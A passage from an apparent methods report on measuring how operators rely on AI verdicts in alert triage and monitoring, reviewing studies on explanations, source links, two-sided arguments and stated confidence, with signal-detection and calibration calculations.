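The doctors could largely tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. They followed 13 of the 28 relevant alerts (46%) and 8 of the 348 irrelevant ones on which the panel could judge their response (2%), which gives a d′ of about 1.9. Their criterion was strict, at about +1.0, so they accepted few alerts of either kind. Whether it was too strict depends on the harm that could have come from the 15 relevant alerts they did not follow, which the study did not estimate. A hospital that knew only that 96% of overrides were justified would not know to ask whether the doctors' criterion was too strict.

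The software's log also understated how often doctors overrode alerts. It recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the doctor had withdrawn or changed the order. Medical records showed that many of these doctors had issued the same prescription again within 48 hours. Counting those cases, at least 155 of the 182 were overrides. A security analyst who closes an alert as the model suggests and then reopens it under another ticket would cause the same undercount.

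An override can also include a precaution. According to Poly and colleagues, one of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient. Monitoring is less disruptive than changing the treatment, so weaker evidence can justify it, and a doctor may be right to reject the recommended change and still watch for harm. Similarly, a security team can leave a server running but put it on a watch list. If the record contains only "accepted" and "overridden", a reviewer can't tell whether the operator took a precaution or did nothing.

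Reviewers' judgments also vary. Two of the intensive-care studies that Poly and colleagues summarise collected data in overlapping months of 2016, and both covered drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in one and none in the other. Differences in the patients, the alerts or the reviewers' criteria may each explain some of that gap. Reviewers within a single study often agreed closely, with reported kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97. Park's panel agreed much less, with kappa values of 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate, and settled its disagreements by discussion. With agreement that low, a second panel could easily have counted 10 or 20 unjustified overrides instead of 15.

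## Testing the effect of clear explanations

So far, experiments have more often found that explanations make people accept more verdicts, including wrong ones. Designers hope that operators will instead use a language model's reasons to spot mistakes. The doctors in those hospital studies were not given such reasons.

### Whether the explanations are correct

An evaluator should find out how often the explanations are correct before testing them on operators. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for smart homes, where a model reads the states of household devices and looks for problems, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. The benchmark contains 4,400 samples, half of them anomalous. Some are snapshots of 62 devices at one moment, and others are sequences of events. For 100 anomalies of each kind, GPT-5-mini compared each model's explanation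 with one written by a person and rated it from 1 to 5. Explanations rated at least 4 counted as valid.

On snapshots, Gemini 3 Pro gave valid explanations for 74% of the anomalies and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 72%. Most other models stayed below 70%. The best model averaged only 3.19 on sequences, which are closer to what most operators see.

The models also did poorly at identifying the devices responsible. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the number of devices in both the model's list and the correct list by the number in either. If the heater and the air conditioner are at fault and the model lists those two plus a humidifier and a window sensor, it scores 2/4, or 0.5. The best average score was 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on sequences.

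These models date from 2025, and newer ones may explain anomalies better. Zou and colleagues also planted the anomalies themselves, partly in data that GPT-5 had generated. Some explanations may have failed because the model missed the anomaly, since GPT-5 flagged only 69% of the snapshot anomalies in the main test. They do not say whether a missed anomaly counted as a failed explanation.

For an alert test, experts should therefore judge the explanation separately from the verdict. Suppose the model correctly labels the web-server alert malicious but blames a stolen password. An operator who looks for a suspicious login finds none and closes the alert. The usual formulas count this as underreliance, although the operator caught a fault in the explanation. If 74% of explanations were valid, about 4 of 14 correct verdicts would have a faulty explanation, which is enough to affect the result.

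The experts can check whether the cited evidence exists, whether it supports the stated cause, and whether that cause is correct. They need to check all three because the verdict can be wrong even when every statement in the explanation is true.

### Clarity, acceptance and discrimination

Operators may find an explanation clear without making better decisions. They may also accept more of the model's verdicts without getting better at telling right ones from wrong ones. An evaluator therefore needs separate measures: a rating for clarity, acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts, and d′ or a similar measure of how well operators tell the two apart.

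All of the data come from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictitious model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The d′ column below is calculated from the study's percentages.

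| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | Rating of the justification, right / wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 5.99 / 5.44 |

Without any support, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible.

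Explanations roughly doubled people's ratings of the justification, and people rated explanations of wrong answers as highly as those of right ones. Agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, with no significant difference reported between the two increases. People accepted answers more readily (the signal detection criterion fell from −0.61 to −0.86) but still accepted wrong answers more often than right ones (d′ stayed below zero), so an evaluator who had only the ratings would have wrongly judged the explanations a success.

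### Links to evidence and contradictions in the text

Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and this difference was statistically significant. Participants caught 32% of the wrong answers with sources alone and 17% with an explanation alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked on a link, compared with 24% if they didn't. They also spent about twice as long on the question when they clicked. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the gap may be because those who clicked were already more careful or doubtful. The links were also genuine and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every product.

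The share of people who check evidence also depends on the setting. Kim and colleagues first ran a smaller study in which 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and the click rate was 64%. In the online experiment it was 26%. An evaluator who sits beside an operator and asks them to think aloud may therefore see much more checking than occurs on a normal shift.

Some explanations in the experiment contradicted themselves. In the Brazil question, the wrong answer was "yes", but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million, half of the continent's population of about 430 million. Participants agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations did not. This comparison is weaker than the others because only three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The answers to those three questions may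 also have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

The result does suggest that people can use an explanation to catch an error that is visible in the text. For example, an operator could notice that the explanation for a "benign" verdict mentions both "no failed logins" and "14 rejected passwords". If a vendor edits explanations to make them more consistent without making the verdicts more accurate, operators will lose that clue.

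### A drone intrusion study and its statistics

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much closer to alert triage. The 57 participants audited alerts from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones by combining network traffic with flight data. A conventional classifier produced the verdicts and was right on 81% of the cases in the researchers' own test data.

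One group saw only the verdict. A second group also had a dashboard with four kinds of explanation: how much each measurement contributed to the verdict, how that measurement affects verdicts in general, the smallest change that would have reversed the verdict, and a tool for trying other changes. The third group could get the same information by asking a language model, Llama 3.1, which answered in prose.

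All participants audited the same 20 alerts. The researchers chose alerts so that the classifier was right on 14 and wrong on 6, and made sure its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right. Participants recorded a decision before and after using the interface, so the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR.

Participants rated the conversational explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90), and their trust was almost the same (4.23 against 4.20). The reported RSR, which measures how often people keep a right first answer when the model is wrong, was 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the conversation. Accuracy in the same three conditions was 0.62, 0.74 and 0.71. Accepting every verdict unread would have given 0.70, so the conversational group got an average of a fifth of an alert more right per person than that policy would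 have.

Nguyen and colleagues call the participants operators, but the entry requirement was experience with AI or machine learning. The paper doesn't show that any of them had monitored drones or worked in security.

The study's statistics have larger problems. For each measure, the researchers report one overall Kruskal–Wallis test, which can show that the groups differ but not which ones. They report no test between the dashboard and the conversation, although their main conclusion compares these two. Given 19 people in each group and the reported standard deviations, the gap of 0.18 in RSR has a standard error of about 0.12, so chance could explain it.

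The test statistics also look too large for 57 people. Dividing the Kruskal–Wallis statistic, H, by one less than the number of participants gives the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups. For RSR, that is 38.26 / 56, or 68%. But the printed means and standard deviations imply that only about 19% of the variation in RSR lies between the groups, which would correspond to an H of about 10.5. For agreement, the printed H is 33.66, while the means and standard deviations imply about 9. These estimates use scores instead of ranks, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

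The printed values do fit an earlier experiment on a different subject. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 online participants judged loan applications. Three of the five groups correspond to those in the drone study: no explanation, a dashboard, and a conversation with a language model. The same rough calculation for all five groups gives an H of about 38 for RSR and 36 for agreement.

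| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Language model | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both papers | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 33.66 |
| Switch fraction, both papers | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 19.14 |
| RAIR, both papers | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 11.01 |
| RSR, both papers | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 38.26 |
| Accuracy, loan study | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 9.09 |
| Accuracy, drone study | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 9.09 |

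Of the 15 means in the drone paper's table, 13 are identical to those in the loan study, as are all 15 standard deviations and all five H values. The two means that differ are the accuracy figures for the groups given explanations. Nguyen and colleagues do not cite the loan study or explain the overlap, and its cause is unknown. Unless they can account for it, their reliance figures shouldn't count as independent evidence or as a finding about intrusion alerts.

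### What the loan study found

The loan study is a better source for those figures because its statistics fit its sample and it reports tests between pairs of groups. Each participant judged whether ten applications were creditworthy, first alone and then with the prediction of a model that was right 70% of the time. RSR was significantly lower with any kind of explanation than with none, and significantly lower with the language model than with the dashboard. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

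The averages also show how often people accepted right and wrong predictions. There were only two possible answers, so if H is now the acceptance rate for right predictions and F the rate for wrong ones,

- agreement = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × F
- accuracy = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × (1 − F)

Solving these for each group shows that people without explanations accepted 76% of right predictions and 70% of wrong ones. People with the dashboard accepted 86% and 85%, and people with the language model accepted 87% and 93%. The language model's explanations were therefore at least as persuasive when the prediction was wrong.

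The average session lasted 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the language model, so participants hadn't simply hurried, although they may have spent some of the extra time waiting for replies. Those who used the language model were also worse than the other groups given explanations at identifying which details of an application mattered most to the prediction.

People who used the language model gave up right answers more often than those with the dashboard. A trust questionnaire would have missed this, because they tended to report slightly less trust, though the difference wasn't significant. He and colleagues suggest that explanations create an illusion of understanding, which would fit the results, but the experiment didn't test this directly. The researchers also added the language-model group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan, so that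 comparison needs repeating, preferably with working operators and real alerts.

### Arguments for and against a verdict

Most explanations argue only for the model's answer, but a model can also argue both sides and let the operator weigh them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this approach with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow the explanations but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1 were right. Four were, and each correct judgment earned a $0.25 bonus.

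There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the long text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, which a second model wrote afterwards. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

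The d′ and c columns are calculated from the acceptance rates in the paper. A more negative c means a greater readiness to accept answers of either kind.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | – |
| summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 64.0% |
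| reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 56.5% |
| one-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 83.0% |
| two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support their conclusion that only these explanations did. People who saw a summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Discrimination was about the same with traces (0.57) as with two-sided explanations (0.54). These two groups differed mainly in their criterion, since people who saw traces were more willing to accept any answer.

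Even the apparent benefit of explanations in general is uncertain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, which gives each d′ a standard error of about 0.18 if the judgments are independent. The difference in d′ between two-sided explanations and no explanation is 0.38, with a standard error of about 0.26. The researchers report no significance tests with these rates.

If the two formats differ mainly in criterion, the choice between them depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless check. Suppose a model returns 1,000 "benign" verdicts, 50 of them wrong, and operators accept them at the rates in the table. With two-sided explanations, operators would catch about 3.5 more wrong verdicts than with traces, but they would also reject about 69 more right ones. Two-sided explanations are therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a needless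 check. The numbers would probably be different at work, where far fewer than half the verdicts are wrong.

The quality of the opposing argument matters too. The prompt asked for reasons on both sides whether or not the answer was wrong. In the paper's example, DeepSeek R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed only mistakes that someone could have made, such as misapplying a symmetry rule. A triage model could similarly add "the source address may be forged" to every alert. That warning can make operators more cautious, but it can't help them tell correct verdicts from incorrect ones. A warning about a particular alert, such as "the search covered only the past hour, and the server's logs show rejected requests before that", gives the operator something to check.

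An evaluator can test for this by shuffling the opposing arguments among alerts of the same kind. If operators do as well with arguments that belong to other alerts, the effect probably comes from general caution. A study by He and colleagues tested a related idea, a conversation that compared the model's reasons with the participant's reasons for their first answer. It made no significant difference to trust or reliance relative to an ordinary scripted conversation.

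People's helpfulness ratings were again a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They rated the one-sided explanation helpful most often, although it gave a lower d′ than the trace or the two-sided version. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. They accepted only 36% of answers when they found the trace unhelpful, but 67% of those judgments were correct. But they gave the rating after deciding, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

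By design, participants in this experiment had no practical way to verify the answer. Operators who can open the logs are in a better position, because verification is one of their main defences. The results apply most directly to trainees, people who can't read the raw data, and operators who have no time to look at it.

### Explanation styles for security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) tested explanations on security alerts with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Rajhans works at Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. Participants classified 16 simulated alerts as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives, four with each style of explanation. Two senior analysts had checked the correct answers beforehand.

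Participants were right on 65% of alerts when the display showed the AI's confidence as a bar or colour, and on 71% when it gave a rationale of two or three sentences. Accuracy was 78% with counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. Some of these explanations also had sliders for trying out changes. Accuracy was 82% with a hybrid display, which had a confidence bar and a rationale that participants could open, but this was not significantly higher than with the counterfactual display.

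The written rationale was the fastest to use, at 16.7 seconds per alert, compared with 21.2 for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals also had the highest workload rating, 58 out of 100, compared with 42 for the rationale. Even if counterfactuals improve judgment, they may take too much time and effort for a long queue.

The experiment can't show whether any of these explanation styles improved reliance. No group worked without an explanation, and Rajhans doesn't report how often the AI was right or separate participants' decisions on correct recommendations from those on incorrect ones. If the AI was right on 90% of the alerts, participants who accepted every recommendation would have scored 90%, and those using the hybrid display could have scored highest just because it was more persuasive.

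Two of the other measures have misleading names. "Trust calibration" is a score on a trust questionnaire, so a higher value means more trust, warranted or not. The "justified reversal rate" counts every case where someone changed their mind after reading an explanation, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one. The study had only 12 practising analysts and 96 decisions for each style, so it is mainly useful as a pilot for a test that separates right from wrong recommendations.

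### A sign of competence or a cheaper check

Researchers have two main accounts of how explanations affect reliance. In the first, people treat an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. Someone who can give reasons usually knows something about the subject, so a fluent explanation, whatever its content, makes the verdict more believable. An early result from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) fits this account. The study tested people on three datasets with a model about as accurate as they were. Working with the model improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

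The second account comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier than working the problem out alone. If the explanation is as hard to check as the problem is to solve, people have little reason to use it and may accept the answer unchecked.

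The loan study fits both accounts. Its explanations described the model's calculation, such as which details of an application had counted most. They did not make it easier to check whether the applicant would repay, so the account based on the effort of checking predicts little benefit. The competence account predicts the increased acceptance that He and colleagues found.

The results for sources are harder to explain with either account alone. People who followed the links did better when the model's answer was wrong, as the second account predicts. But Kim and colleagues also found that some participants treated links as a sign of credibility, and others saw their absence as a warning. A link can therefore affect whether people accept an answer even when they don't use it to check the answer.

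Both mechanisms may operate at once, with the first changing the acceptance criterion and the second improving discrimination. Certain changes to the display can help an evaluator separate them.

| Change to the display | Prediction if explanations are a sign of competence | Prediction if they make checking cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasons with an equally fluent restatement of the alert | acceptance stays high | discrimination falls to the verdict-only level |
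| Add a link that opens the exact log lines behind each claim | acceptance of right and wrong verdicts rises | acceptance of wrong verdicts falls |
| Keep the explanation but move the logs to a separate program | little change | operators accept more wrong verdicts |
| Use alerts that take longer to investigate unaided | little change in the effect | the explanation helps more, if the check itself stays quick |

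Replacing the explanation with a restatement of the model's conclusion is the most informative change and one of the easiest to make. The restatement should match the real explanation in length and tone but contain no new evidence. If acceptance rises as much with the restatement as with the real explanation, the increase isn't evidence that operators used the reasons.

If explanations help by making the model's verdicts easier to check, their benefit in monitoring should depend on the kind of claim they make. In a plant with hundreds of sensors, an explanation that names one inlet valve lets the operator check a single trend chart. A nurse who reads that an alarm came from a loose electrode can look at the patient. Each check takes seconds and could show that the verdict is wrong.

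A claim such as "no other activity from this address" is harder to check, because a security analyst has to repeat the search and perhaps widen it. A button that reruns the model's search over a longer period would make the check much easier. The account predicts the largest benefit for these "benign" verdicts, provided that the logs contain the activity the model missed. If a log source was offline, the wider search will also find nothing and may make the analyst more confident in a wrong verdict.

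A list of the measurements that contributed most to a verdict will probably help least. To check that "packet interval" was decisive, an operator would have to know its normal range and then decide whether the deviation means an attack, which is most of the original investigation. The competence account predicts that such a list will still make operators more likely to accept the verdict, particularly if a language model rewrites it as confident prose.

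In any of these tests, records of which logs operators opened can help explain a change in acceptance. Suppose a new explanation lowers acceptance of wrong "benign" verdicts from 60% to 45%, but operators open the logs no more often than before. They may have spotted a contradiction in the text, or they may have become more suspicious in general. If acceptance of correct verdicts has fallen by as much, suspicion is the more likely reason.

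## Testing the effect of stated uncertainty

Many monitoring displays show the operator how likely the verdict is to be wrong, using a figure such as "benign, 90%", a phrase such as "probably benign", or highlighting on the doubtful parts of the text. Unlike a link to a log line, a confidence figure gives the operator nothing to check, so it helps only if it is accurate and the operator interprets it as intended. An evaluator should test accuracy and interpretation separately.

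Suppose a model states 90% confidence in a batch of verdicts, 72% of them are right, and the operator believes that 85% are. The model is overconfident by 18 percentage points. The operator discounts its figure by 5 points, so they overestimate the verdicts' accuracy by 13. If a trainer taught the operator to take the figure at face value, the overestimate would grow to 18 points. If engineers corrected the figure to 72% and the operator kept subtracting 5, the operator would underestimate the accuracy by 5 points. Someone who measured only the 13-point error wouldn't know whether to fix the model's stated confidence or the operator's discount.

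The error matters when it changes a decision. If these verdicts are all "benign", the operator sees a 15% chance of an attack when the true chance is 28%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless check, the threshold for checking an alert is 2%. Both figures are far above that, so the operator should open the logs either way. But if the threshold for cutting off the server's outside connections is 20%, the operator will wrongly leave them open.

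### Whether the stated confidence is accurate

Three measures compare stated confidence with the truth:

- calibration error = the sum, over groups of verdicts with similar stated confidence, of (verdicts in the group / all verdicts) × |average stated confidence − share right|
- Brier score = the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one
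- AUROC = the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half

Lower is better for the first two metrics. For AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table shows all three for 100 verdicts, 72 of them right. In the last two rows, the model separates an easy half (45 of 50 right) from a hard half (27 of 50 right).

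| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every verdict | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 72% on every verdict | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the easy half, 80% on the hard half | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 90% on the easy half, 54% on the hard half | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The model that always states 72% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which verdicts to check. The model that states 99% and 80% is badly overconfident, but an operator who checked its 80% verdicts first would find most of the errors. The two models have almost equal Brier scores because the score combines calibration and ranking. An evaluator should report calibration, ranking and the Brier score.

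Poor ranking, as in the second row, is the more serious fault because relabelling cannot fix it. Engineers with enough past alerts can turn the third row into the fourth without changing the model, by relabelling "99%" as "90%" and "80%" as "54%".

Relabelling works only while the mix of alerts stays the same. Suppose engineers calibrate "malicious, 90%" on a benchmark in which half the alerts are attacks. If only 1% of live alerts are attacks, and both attacks and harmless alerts look the same as they did in the benchmark, the display will still show 90%, but only 8.3% of those verdicts will be right. A vendor's calibration tests therefore need to be repeated on alerts from the operators' own queue.

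### How a system obtains a confidence figure

Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to each candidate. The simplest confidence figure compares the probabilities of the tokens "benign" and "malicious". *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) uses token probabilities this way to score verdicts on system logs.

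A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of "true". Another variant reads the probabilities of digits. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model begins to write a decimal, and the method averages over the ten digits that could come next:

confidence = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

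If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.1, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.90.

Repeated sampling runs the model on the same alert several times and measures how often its verdicts agree. Disagreement between different models can serve the same purpose. *ALARM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a smart-home monitor in which several models analyze the same video. The system scores how much their descriptions differ, how much their reasoning differs, and how often they change their answers after receiving extra information, then takes a weighted sum of the three scores.

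The third approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model a question with its full answer and requests a number from 0 to 100. Tsegai and colleagues do something similar in the triage system whose agents challenge and judge each verdict. Under their prompt, the final judge should give confidence of 0.8 or more only to verdicts that the evidence directly supports, and should disregard how persuasive the arguments were. These are sensible grades of evidence, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether verdicts graded 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

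*Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences, and that consistency methods need several runs. If an agent takes a minute per alert, ten runs take ten minutes one after another, or ten times the computing power at once.

Agreement between runs can also mislead in triage. If a log source is offline, every run will get the same empty search result and may reach the same wrong "benign" verdict. The runs would reveal that kind of doubt only if they varied the searches as well as the wording of the answer.

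### How well these methods work

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the approaches on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. On 50 difficult science questions, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.31 for repeated sampling, 0.21 for asking and 0.19 for P(True). But asking did best on a second measure, which tracks the error rate as the model answers fewer questions, keeping those it is surest of. With so few questions, chance could explain all these differences. On 50 competition mathematics problems, asking produced a usable number only three times, and the numbers hardly varied. The paper concludes that no method was reliable enough on its own to decide when the model should withhold an answer.

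Smaller models are worse at stating how confident they should be. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A plant or hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep data private could easily end up with a display that almost always shows high confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence shifted with the phrasing of the prompt, though less in larger models, so an evaluator has to test the exact prompt the product uses.

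Training can improve calibration. The method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reduced the calibration error of sampling-based confidence from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar kinds. The error on unfamiliar questions is still large, and a new customer's network will often be unfamiliar in this sense.

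The most relevant results come from *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026), which examined system-log anomaly detectors built on language models. The detectors' confidence often exceeded 0.9 when they mistook an abnormal log for a normal one, but was much lower when they made the opposite mistake. An operator who reviews only low-confidence verdicts would therefore tend to catch false alarms but overlook anomalies the detector missed.

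The paper treats this as a calibration fault that mainly affects abnormal logs, but part of the pattern would appear even with perfect calibration. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 logs normal with 98% confidence, and 980 of them are. The stated confidence is accurate, but the 20 missed anomalies also carry 98% confidence. Because anomalies are rare, the calibration error will be large if it is calculated on abnormal logs alone. The operator doesn't know which logs are abnormal, so an evaluator should group verdicts by what the display shows and measure the share of "normal, 98%" verdicts that are right.

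### What people infer from the model's words

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both a model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in those answers. They took the model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to participants. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 of the model's answers with its ordinary explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

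| Model and questions | AUROC, model's own confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' confidence, mostly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were not significantly better at spotting errors.

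In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The phrase varied independently of the model's real confidence. People's estimates rose with each step up in stated certainty. They also rose with length, although the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of certainty with no reasons. Adding three paragraphs of explanation to "probably benign" may therefore cancel the doubt that the phrase conveys.

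Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated than in the first experiment and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This analysis reused existing data, so nobody saw a series of consistently accurate phrases. People who did might learn to rely on the phrases more or stop reading the explanation.

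Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. People also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the phrase matched the model's confidence. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions, so recognising a doubtful answer did not help them choose a better one.

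### Numbers, phrases and highlighting

Verbal phrases are quick to read, but small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after each of many introductory phrases. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm quite sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" could be chance, but the gap between either of them and "I'm not sure" is too large to be chance. Letting the model choose its own wording may therefore change how much operators rely on it without any change in the evidence.

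Whether uncertainty is stated in the first person may also matter. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a preregistered experiment with 404 people who answered medical questions with a model's help. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. Impersonal phrases such as "there is uncertainty, but…" had a weaker effect. The models of that period are out of date, but the finding is about readers, so it may well still apply. Alert displays often use an impersonal style, and an evaluator could test both versions with almost no extra effort.

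A language model's answer contains many claims, and a single uncertainty score can't show which of them is in doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. In the study, 192 people, split into four groups of 48, saw the same eight medical questions and GPT-4o mini answers, half of them wrong. The first group saw no uncertainty. The second saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities. The third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with the model's stated uncertainty on each. The fourth saw one bar showing uncertainty for the whole answer. All participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

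The d′ and c columns are calculated from the agreement rates in the paper's text.

| Uncertainty shown on | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | −0.49 | 66% |
| words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | −0.69 | 65% |
| arguments | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | −0.48 | 65% |
| the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | −0.43 | 62% |

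Shading the words raised overall agreement significantly, from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about the same for right and wrong answers. People may have been reassured because most of the text was unshaded. A token can also have a low probability just because the model had several synonyms to choose from, so the shading may mark words that don't affect the verdict and miss a high-probability phrase, such as "no other activity", that does.

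The diagram of arguments did not change agreement, but it reduced outside checking. People searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without an uncertainty display, and opened fewer links. The size of the drop in link use is unclear because the paper reports an overall rate of 32% for this group but rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which can't average to 32%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere, but it didn't make them more accurate. A display that leads operators to skip the raw logs isn't worthwhile unless it improves their accuracy.

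None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in d′ could be due to chance. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because each level used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different graphic. The researchers defend this as realistic, since each level needs its own method. Even so, an evaluator should describe a result as "this shaded display raised agreement" and not as a general effect of marking words.

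### Why accurate confidence may change trust but not decisions

In an early experiment, reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. For each of 40 cases, participants made a prediction, then chose between their own answer and a model's. The researchers had checked that the model's confidence was well calibrated, and they spread the cases evenly from 50% to 100% confidence. Half the participants saw the confidence as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10".

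Participants who saw the model's confidence switched to its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%. Participants who didn't see the figure switched at about the same rate regardless of the model's confidence. By the usual definition, showing the figure calibrated people's trust case by case, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

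The model was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. There were only two possible answers, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. The model must therefore have been right in most of the disagreements at every confidence level. The best policy based on confidence alone was to follow the model every time, even when its confidence was 55%. The display did encourage people to follow the model when its confidence was high, but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases.

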